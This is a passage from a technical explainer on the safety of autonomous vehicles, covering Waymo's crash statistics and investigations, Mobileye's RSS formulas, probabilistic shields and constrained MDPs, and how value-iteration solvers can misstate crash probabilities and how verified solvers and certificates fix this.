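Driverless cars have since driven far enough to be compared with human drivers. The most detailed figures come from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs about 4,000 robotaxis in US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

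| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | −82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 88 | 169 | −48% |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The reductions are largest for crashes at intersections and crashes with pedestrians, the situations that planners like Bouton's address. The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, which include cases where another car hit a Waymo from behind. The Waymo can do less to prevent those.

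The distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the fleet has not passed their test, because it has been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on Tucson.com, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car hit them. Even if that were the only death, a fleet with the national human death rate would have as few over this distance about 20% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes on their own.

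In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provided an independent check on the other figures. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* adds that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, but that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

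Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes con* (2026) reports several objections, including that the average human-driven car is older and has fewer safety features, so comparing it with Waymo's cars may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo's page cites a study, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, that compared Waymo's cars with newer cars as well. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

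Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that totals of this kind can hide unusual failures and minor incidents. Infobae also reports that federal records, which count any physical contact, list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. That number is hard to compare with human crashes, many of which go unreported. Waymo says 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph. IIHS president David Harkey warns that current data collection isn't good enough to track a large expansion. Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, so a good average doesn't show that the latest version is as safe as earlier ones.

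### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing. Waymo cars repeatedly failed to do so in Atlanta and Austin. No collision resulted, so the crash statistics don't include these incidents. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and issued a recall over the problem in December.

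In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cites the agency's filing, which states that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The inquiry is not a finding of a defect, and the agency does not yet know what caused the later incidents.

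The cause of one of them is already fairly clear. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Given that answer, even the best possible planner would have driven on, as it would have in Tempe given the wrong classification.

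In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, Waymo's safety chief says the company is confident its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and mentions that human drivers in Austin used to pass stopped buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo had about two dozen violations at that point. Waymo cars make up a small share of Austin's traffic, so the comparison means little without the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

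On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, by Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

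That is probably a fair measure of how fast the car reacts, but it treats the approach speed of 17 mph as given. A car braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped short of the child if its starting speed had been at most √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, which is roughly one mile per hour slower. Whether a car should pass a queue outside a school at 17 mph or 15 depends on the cost of delay against the cost of hitting a child, which is the same question as the choice of C. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off times, including whether they keep to speed limits.

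### What developers offer in place of proof

In the NTSB's description, Uber's software used predicted paths and fixed rules for emergencies, with no sign of a policy computed from an MDP. Waymo's safety page describes how the company tests its software but not how the software chooses a manoeuvre, so it doesn't show whether the planner solves an explicit MDP or is largely learned from data. The page also gives no proof that the planner is optimal, or that the car can't cause a crash in some defined set of situations. The safe regions for ACAS X do give a guarantee of this second kind, for pilots who comply with its advice.

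Before each release, Waymo prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It evaluates every new version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operations. Some tests simulate the software in reconstructions of real crashes. In reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is a better test of planning, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights never starts most of the conflicts behind the first result. Waymo also compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and watching the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver.

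A safety case can cover things that an MDP leaves out, such as sensor faults, remote assistants and maintenance, but there is no fixed threshold for "unreasonable" risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that releasing cars early may help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could turn the public against the technology and stop it. A developer that sets its own criteria and judges its own evidence has a commercial interest in the answer. Waymo says that independent analysts review its process, and its crash record is good evidence that the process works for common kinds of crash, but weaker evidence for rare situations. The school bus fix presumably went through the same process, and most of the violations that NHTSA had identified by November 2026 happened after the fix.

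## Restricting a system to safe actions instead of optimising it

Some researchers and developers think a safe vehicle doesn't need an optimal policy. They would restrict it to safe actions and have a program choose among those for speed and comfort. A suboptimal choice would then delay the passenger a little, but it wouldn't make the trip unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue this from the statistics of learning. In their example, a car learning to overtake earns between −1 and 1 for each attempt without an accident. If an accident has probability p, its penalty r must be much larger than 1/p to matter, as in the break-even calculation of Knox and colleagues. The variance of the reward then grows with p · r², so it exceeds a million for a one-in-a-million accident. Measuring a policy's average reward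 to within ±0.1 would take roughly 400 million attempts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the car learn only its goals for comfortable driving, and a planner that doesn't learn turns those goals into a path under hard safety constraints.

This is a good argument against learning safety by trial and error. It is much weaker against solving a known model, because dynamic programming adds up the probabilities and has no sampling noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object to the model itself, because other road users don't necessarily behave in a Markovian way.

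### Capping the crash probability

A constrained MDP still optimises reward but treats safety as a separate constraint. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the solver looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a bound. If only a crash has a cost, and that cost is 1, the bound is a limit on the crash probability.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes, and its operator accepts at most one crash in 1,000 trips.

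| Route | Minutes saved | Crashes per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 3 |
| Quiet path | 0 | 0.5 |

Always taking the main road breaks the limit, and always taking the quiet path saves no time. If the robot takes the main road with probability q, its crash probability is 0.0005 + 0.0025q, which reaches the limit of 0.001 at q = 0.2. The best policy therefore takes the main road with probability 0.2 on each trip and saves two minutes on average.

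A crash penalty can't reproduce this policy reliably. The main road is always better if the penalty is below 4,000 minutes, and the quiet path is always better if it is above 4,000. At exactly 4,000, both routes and every mixture of them are equally good.

A linear programme can solve such problems. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the system takes each action in each state, and the cap is one more inequality. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses results that Altman published in 1999 to show that the number of constraints limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) shows that randomised policies, like the coin toss between the hurried and patient policies on the sidewalk, can also be Pareto-optimal.

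Randomising is awkward when people bear the risk, since one trip in five has three times the permitted crash probability. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) avoids this by requiring the cap to hold from every point of a trip onwards. At least one optimal policy then needs no randomising. If the cap also applies after the delivery robot has chosen its route, the robot can only take the quiet path.

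Discounting can also weaken the cap. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which models a car at an intersection, discounts future costs as well as future rewards, so a crash far in the future counts little toward the cap.

### Shields

A shield checks each action as the system chooses it and blocks those that could break a safety requirement. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues combined shields with reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

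A program builds the shield from a safety requirement and a coarse model, without probabilities, of what the environment can do. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model permits, and finds all the states from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in that set.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres and fill the tank before the valve can close again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres.

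Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the requirement and blocks an action only if, according to the model, that action could lead to a violation. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the experiments for which they give times. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall with a shield, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In a grid with a moving opponent, only one learner found the best route. It submitted its three preferred actions in order and received no penalty when the shield overruled it. Other shielded learners found worse routes but stayed safe, a trade-off that supporters of this approach accept. The shield has to stay on after training because the learner may still prefer actions that the shield has always replaced.

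On a real road almost every action has some chance of ending in a crash, so a shield of this kind would block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, made the requirement relative. A probabilistic model checker computes each action's risk, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield allows the action if

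δ · (risk of this action) ≤ risk of the safest action

The operator chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions are allowed, at δ = 0.5 an action may have up to twice the lowest risk, and at δ = 0 every action is allowed. A similar rule allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least δ times that of the safest available action.

The shield was tested in the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The table gives results over 300 training games.

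| Maze and number of ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6, two | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10, three | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25, four | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield covered only the next ten moves, too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Computing it took about 10 minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% with a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit. These results come from learners early in training, so they are weak evidence of how much a shield would help a fully trained system.

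Bouton and other colleagues tried a similar restriction on a simulated car in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In 10,000 simulations, a trained car limited to acceptable actions and a car that picked among those actions at random both had a collision rate of 0.00. The random car took three to four and a half times as long to cross as the trained one. This clearly illustrates the case for "safe but suboptimal", because the poor choices slowed the car without raising its collision rate.

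### How small losses add up

Both forms of the probabilistic rule evaluate each action on the assumption that the safest choices will follow, but nothing forces the learner to make those choices. Suppose a car could finish its trip with no risk, and its shield requires each action to keep at least 99% of the best safety probability. The shield then allows an action with a 1% chance of a crash. If the car takes such an action at each of 100 decisions, the shield never intervenes, and the car arrives safely with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In general, n decisions can reduce the safety probability to δⁿ times the best available.

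The rule that Jansen and colleagues used compares an action's risk with the least risk available, and it is much stricter when the least risk is small. After n decisions, the total risk can be at most the least risk divided by δⁿ. With δ = 0.99 and a least risk of one in a million, the limit is 2.7 in a million after 100 decisions and 2.3% after 1,000, which take 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. If the least risk is zero, the rule allows no risky action.

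These are worst cases, and on many stretches of road no risky action is worth taking. But a learner rewarded for speed will tend to take any risk the shield permits if it saves time, so it is better to choose the shield's slack deliberately.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely. They suggest a stricter shield that assumes the worst choices will follow, but such a shield may leave the system with no permitted action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that no shield can in general guarantee safety and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a system to one of two states, left or right, each with a safe action and an action that always crashes, and the limit is a crash probability of 50%. A policy that chooses the crash in only one state is within the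 limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always crashes. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other state. If it permits the crash on the left, it must block the one on the right, so it interferes with a policy that crashes only on the right and is within the limit.

### Shields with a risk budget

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 repair the guarantee by limiting the total risk over a run. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk budget. If the budgets add up to at most ε and the system starts where its backup policy meets the same limit, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For a total of 1% over 100 decisions, each decision gets 0.01% on average, a hundredth of the 1% that δ = 0.99 allowed in the example.

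*ProSh* (2025) also tracks a budget, and its shield changes the learner's probability of picking each action. Its guarantee depends on the error in a learned estimate of future cost shrinking to zero, which is easier to prove for a lookup table than for a neural network.

Heck and colleagues recommend a shield that starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the choices it blocked and permits one only if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. Updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee, even though each version would be safe by itself.

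The new shield was compared with one that allows a fixed amount of extra risk per decision. The fixed-allowance shield exceeded the limit on failure probability in 12 of 36 test settings. In one, a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out, and a reward-seeking agent without a shield failed with probability 0.479. The fixed-allowance shield left that probability unchanged for limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, while the new shield reduced it to 0.010, 0.047 and 0.062 respectively.

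In some of the tests, the new shield still blocked choices unnecessarily. It allowed only about 81% of the choices of a cautious drone agent, although the agent's failure probability was 0.014, the limit was 0.2, and none of its choices needed blocking. The shield also needs the whole MDP in advance, but it is fast. It answered more than 700 queries a second even on the slowest model, so computing time shouldn't be the obstacle for a vehicle that decides ten times a second.

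### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, took a different route and wrote the limit as a set of formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
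- Treat the right of way as something others give and you don't take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

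If both cars are moving at 20 m/s (45 mph) and, for illustration, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car travels 10.25 m before it brakes and 44.1 m while braking, and the front car stops in 25 m. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 m.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 29 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| The rear car responds after 1 s | 44 m |
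| The rear car manages only 3 m/s² | 59 m |

When the gap becomes too short, the proper response is for the rear car to accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof goes from one safe moment to the next, showing that a collision can't happen while the gap is safe and that the proper response prevents one until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. With several cars nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. This way of combining limits has a proof, unlike the way ACAS X combines several intruders.

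RSS is meant to keep a car from ever causing an accident. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car on a busy highway, with others on every side, can't prevent one of them from swerving into it. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

### The case against counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS partly because they think statistics can't establish that a car is safe. They put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and argue that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the driving would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

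One argument against relying on simulation is that a simulator can predict one policy's accident rate well and be wrong about the next. A new policy might do something odd once in a hundred million times that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction.

If cars average 30 mph, their figure for human drivers is about three times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure. The argument is strongest for deaths, since Waymo's fleet has already collected useful statistics on injuries. RSS also needs statistics, because it covers only planning. A car that follows it still has to detect other road users correctly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to validate the sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

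### Objections to RSS

The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B. In the 29-metre example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at up to about 7 m/s (16 mph). A very large B would avoid this, but at 20 m/s the minimum distance would approach 54 m, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values.

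Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined RSS in a joint project with Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They point out that a car can't determine how well the one in front brakes, since its owner may have fitted better tyres. It may not have an accurate estimate of its own braking ability either, because brakes overheat and wear. Ice and hills also reduce braking, and tight curves use grip the car needs to stop. Few people would want to use a car that always assumed the worst case for all of these.

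They also found that the formula can give a distance too short to prevent a collision while both cars are still braking. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car responds after 1 s without accelerating and then brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car can only brake at 5 m/s². The formula gives 20 + 25 − 40 = 5 m. But the rear car closes the gap by 2.5 m while responding and by another 4.2 m before the speeds match, so it needs 6.7 m. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so the theorem is still correct, but a developer who applied the formula to a car that brakes harder than the one in front could get an unsafe distance.

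Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small categories, such as an icy hill or a flat dry road, and proving safety within each one. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right category. This approach seems sensible, but it brings probability back into the safety argument.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original rules weren't written in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this with a proof in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. The proof covers motion along a lane but not lane changes.

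In 2019 Koopman and colleagues reported that Mobileye was using RSS in its fleet of automated test cars. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposed extending RSS to driver-assistance systems, with smoother braking. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that such safety models make about other road users. The standard doesn't set the values for those assumptions, which determine how cautious a car is.

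### What a shield still has to compute

Probabilistic shields use the lowest risk achievable from each state, and they replace any action they block with the safest one. Finding the safest action is itself an optimisation problem, with safety as the only objective. In Stefan Pranger's 2025 lecture on probabilistic shielding at Graz University of Technology, the risks come directly from value iteration. In the lecture's example, a robot must avoid stepping onto lava within the next two steps, and the shield blocks any action with a risk above 5%. Beside the lava, the only permitted action is moving away, which still has a risk of 3.2%.

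Two rounds of value iteration give the exact risk over a two-step horizon, apart from rounding. Over an unbounded horizon, value iteration that starts from zero approaches the risk from below, so stopping too early can make an action look safer than it is.

A shield does not need the exact optimum if it has a bound that errs on the safe side. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a proven upper bound on the least risk. If the bound is too high, the shield blocks more than necessary but remains safe. The method also enlarges the state space, which may slow learning. RSS needs no solver because its developers worked out the worst case by hand, as Jeannin and colleagues did for the safe regions of ACAS X.

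Safe but suboptimal decisions are enough for speed and comfort, but a shield's safety calculation needs either the optimum or a proved bound on it. A faulty solver could supply a wrong number for both the shield's check and its fallback.

A shield also inherits any errors in the model it is built from. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem by building an interval MDP from recorded data, so that with a stated confidence the shield permits only actions that are safe in the true MDP. This protects against misjudged probabilities, but only for events the model includes. In Tempe, a shield would have let the car drive on if its model had no pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

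## MDP solvers that return wrong answers

A probabilistic shield relies on risk estimates from value iteration, and these can be badly wrong even if the code has no bugs. The usual cause is the algorithm's stopping rule.

Suppose that at each step a vehicle crashes with probability p, reaches safety with probability p, and otherwise stays in its current state, with probability 1 − 2p. The two endings are equally likely, so the true probability that it eventually crashes is 0.5. With p = 0.0000001, the vehicle stays in this state for 5 million steps on average, or about six days at ten steps a second.

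Value iteration starts from a guess of 0 and repeatedly applies

x ← p + (1 − 2p) · x

After the first round, x, the estimated crash probability, is 0.0000001. A common rule is to stop when no value has changed by more than 0.000001 in a round. The change here is a tenth of that, so the program stops after one round and reports a crash probability of one in ten million.

A relative stopping rule, which compares the change in x with x itself, does better but still gives a wrong answer. If the program stops once the change is below a millionth of x, it runs for about 912,000 rounds and reports 0.083, a sixth of the true probability.

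The error can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the vehicle has a second action that crashes with probability 1% and otherwise reaches safety at once. Under the absolute rule, the program compares an estimated crash risk of 0.0000001 for waiting with 0.01 for the second action, stops, and recommends waiting, which ends in a crash half the time. The relative rule gives the right choice here. But if the second action had a 10% risk, the program would stop under the relative rule with an estimate of 0.083 for waiting and again recommend it.

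### Small changes and large errors

In this example, one round changes the value by p + (1 − 2p)x − x = 2p · (0.5 − x). This is 2p times the remaining error, so the error is 5 million times the change.

Discounting shrinks value iteration's error in every round, so the latest change limits the remaining error. For γ = 0.95, the error is at most 19 times that change. Without a discount, no such factor holds for every model, so a small change doesn't guarantee a small error.

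The problem can occur even without small transition probabilities. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2015) gives an example in which every random move has probability 1/2. The system starts in the middle of a row of 21 states, numbered 0 to 20, and moves one state left or right. From then on, it either moves one state further out or jumps back to the middle, until it reaches an end. By symmetry, it ends at state 0 half the time.

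Value iteration gives state 1 the value 1/2 in the first round, state 2 the value 1/4 in the second, and so on, with the changes halving each time. In the tenth round, the middle state gets its first value, 1/1024, and a program that stops when the changes fall below 0.001 reports a probability of about 0.001 instead of 0.5. Accident models can easily have this shape, because several things have to go wrong in a row and the system usually recovers in between.

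Value iteration started from 0 approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early underestimates it. This error is cautious when estimating the probability of reaching a goal but dangerous when estimating the probability of a crash.

### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs value iteration twice in parallel. One run starts from 0 and gives lower bounds. The other starts from 1, except at states known to have probability 0, and gives upper bounds. The true probability always lies between them, so the program can stop once the gap is as small as the user requires. The bounds for the vehicle that mostly stays put develop as follows.

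| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |
| 912,000 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 5 million | 0.316 | 0.684 |
| 20 million | 0.491 | 0.509 |
| 69 million | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 |

After one round, the user can see that the program has barely narrowed down the answer. This method takes more computation, however. In the example with 21 states, Haddad and Monmege needed 10,548 rounds to reach bounds of 0.4995 and 0.5005, while the usual rule stops after ten.

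The number of rounds this can take also has an upper bound. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model, and suppose that under any policy the system has a chance of at least η^I of reaching an end within I steps. The gap is then multiplied by at most 1 − η^I every I rounds. For the 21 states, η is 1/2 and I is 10, which guarantees a gap of 0.001 after about 70,700 rounds, nearly seven times the number needed. With η = 0.01 and the same I, the bound would exceed 10²¹ rounds, too many to be useful.

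Baier, Klein and colleagues extended the method to expected rewards in 2017. An expected reward has no natural maximum, so the program must first compute an upper bound to start from.

Quatmann and Katoen's *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents another method that gives sound bounds, and reports that it is a reasonable alternative to interval iteration on a large set of benchmarks. Policy iteration with exact fractions avoids the stopping problem because it solves the equation x = p + (1 − 2p)x directly and gets 0.5, but the fractions can become very long on large models.

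### Loops that hold up the upper bound

The lower bound always rises to the true probability, but the upper bound can get stuck above it. In the four-state example, the loop through a4 keeps the upper bound at its starting value of 1 while the lower bound reaches 0.56, so the gap of 0.44 never closes.

The two states support each other's value even though looping between them never reaches the goal. Such a loop is an end component, a set of states with actions that can keep the system in those states forever.

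The older technique of finding the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1 and fixing their values in advance doesn't help here, because the true value of q0 and q1 is 0.56. Haddad and Monmege instead collapse each of the largest end components into a single state that keeps only the actions that can leave the loop. This doesn't change the best probability, since a policy can move between any two states of the loop with certainty and leave from whichever is best.

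Collapsing q0 and q1 into one state leaves only a2 and a3. The upper bound is then 0.6 after one round and 0.56 after two, when it equals the lower bound. Collapsing also removes the tie between a3 and a4, so the program can't return the policy that loops forever.

A program that minimises the chance of a crash has the same problem. Suppose q3 is the crash. The lowest crash probability is 0, because always choosing a4 avoids the crash, but the upper bound stays at 0.44, the risk of a3. When minimising, the program can fix this by assigning 0 to every such loop that doesn't contain the crash, since a policy can stay there forever.

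Finding the loops doesn't involve rounding, because it depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities (Hartmanns, *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, 2021).

### Faults in real solvers

The unsound rule was common in practice. According to Haddad and Monmege, PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, computes these probabilities by value iteration. By 2025, most model checkers used variants of value iteration that return an interval containing the true value, typically 0.000001 wide, according to Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. They extended Storm, another model checker, so that its interval iteration also produces evidence that its answers are right.

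The repairs also had faults. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that a version of interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta never converges on some inputs. They also found an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration. It causes a problem on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection, so tests on the other 77 would have missed it.

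Most of the aircraft and robot calculations described earlier ran for a fixed number of rounds or used a linear programme, so they didn't depend on a stopping rule. The exception is the sidewalk calculation that Junges and colleagues stopped early without bounding the loss. Interval iteration could have bounded it, since that simplified model was an ordinary MDP.

### Rounding errors

Computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits, and they round the result of each operation to the nearest number they can store. In this arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and 0.1 + 0.7 slightly below 0.8. A program can therefore reject a system whose crash probability is exactly 0.3 when the limit is 0.3. It can also accept a system whose probability is exactly 0.8 when the requirement is strictly below 0.8.

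These errors are tiny compared with the uncertainty in most transition probabilities, which was about four percentage points for the corridor robot. They matter mainly because a solver performs a very large number of operations, and without further analysis nobody knows how large the accumulated error is.

Rounding errors are simple to control in interval iteration. The program rounds down when computing a lower bound and up when computing an upper bound. With three digits, for example, 1/3 becomes 0.333 in the lower calculation and 0.334 in the upper one. Rounding then widens the interval but can't push the true value out of it. Modern processors have built-in instructions for this kind of rounding.

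However, the bounds may stop moving before they meet. If p were 10⁻¹¹ in the state that mostly loops back to itself, each round would eventually change the bounds by too little for the computer to store, and they would stall roughly 0.00001 apart, ten times the usual tolerance. The answer would still be correct, but less precise than the user asked for.

### A verified interval iteration

Kohlen and colleagues wrote an interval iteration program and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL. They first proved that the true probability lies between the two bounds after any number of rounds, and that the bounds converge once the loops have been collapsed. In their earlier proof, Haddad and Monmege had asserted without details that every policy in the collapsed model has a counterpart in the original. For the minimising case, Kohlen and colleagues replaced this assertion with a proof that collapsing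 preserves the probability of reaching the target within any given number of steps.

They then turned the algorithm into an efficient program in small stages and proved that each stage preserves correctness. The final program is in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers also use for C and Rust.

They proved that each arithmetic operation turns lower bounds into lower bounds and upper bounds into upper bounds, even when rounding makes the program choose the wrong action. Suppose two actions have true values 5 and 6, and the stored lower bounds are 4 and 3. The program takes the minimum, 3, from the second action, although the first has the lower true value. But 3 is still a lower bound for the true minimum of 5. The rule applies only to nonnegative numbers, because −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) · (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 · 1 = 1.

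The final theorem guarantees that, for every valid MDP within the program's size limit, the true probability for each state lies between the two numbers the program returns. It doesn't guarantee that the numbers are close together. If the program reaches its maximum number of rounds, it returns a wider interval that is still correct.

Kohlen and colleagues built the program into mcsta and compared it with two unverified versions, one in C# with ordinary rounding and one in C with directed rounding. They used 49 benchmark problems, each with between one million and 100 million states, and a tolerance of 0.000001. The verified program was about as fast as the other two and reached the tolerance on every problem within the ten-minute limit. The verified and C versions each used about 20% more memory than the C# version. The results of the verified and C# versions differed by much less than the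 tolerance, so ordinary rounding caused no visible errors on these problems.

The benchmarks leave out the hardest case, models with non-trivial loops, which Chatterjee and colleagues note are missing from the standard collection these problems came from. Kohlen and colleagues proved that collapsing the loops is mathematically correct, but the code that does it in mcsta is unverified, and the reported times don't include this step. Schäffeler's dissertation explains that the bounds remain valid even if the loops are left in, though they may never meet. A mistake in the collapsing code is worse, because the verified program would then give correct bounds for the wrong model. The code that reads and builds the model is also unverified.

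### Certificates instead of verified solvers

Another approach is to leave the solver unverified and check each answer. Chatterjee and colleagues designed certificates, which are extra output that lets a simple program confirm a bound. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that a bound is correct if its certificate passes, and generated a checker from the proof.

To verify an upper bound, a checker needs only a number x for each state. It applies one Bellman update to all the numbers, and if none of them rises, every x is at least the true probability. This is because value iteration from 0 starts at or below x and each update preserves that order, so its limit, the true probability, can't exceed x.

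Suppose the solver reports that the crash probability from the state that mostly stays put is at most 0.5000005. One update gives 0.5000004999999, which is lower, so the claim is proved. Interval iteration takes 69 million rounds to find this number, but the checker needs only one line of arithmetic. If the solver instead reports 0.0000001, the update gives almost 0.0000002, which is higher, so the checker rejects it. It rejects 0.083 for the same reason.

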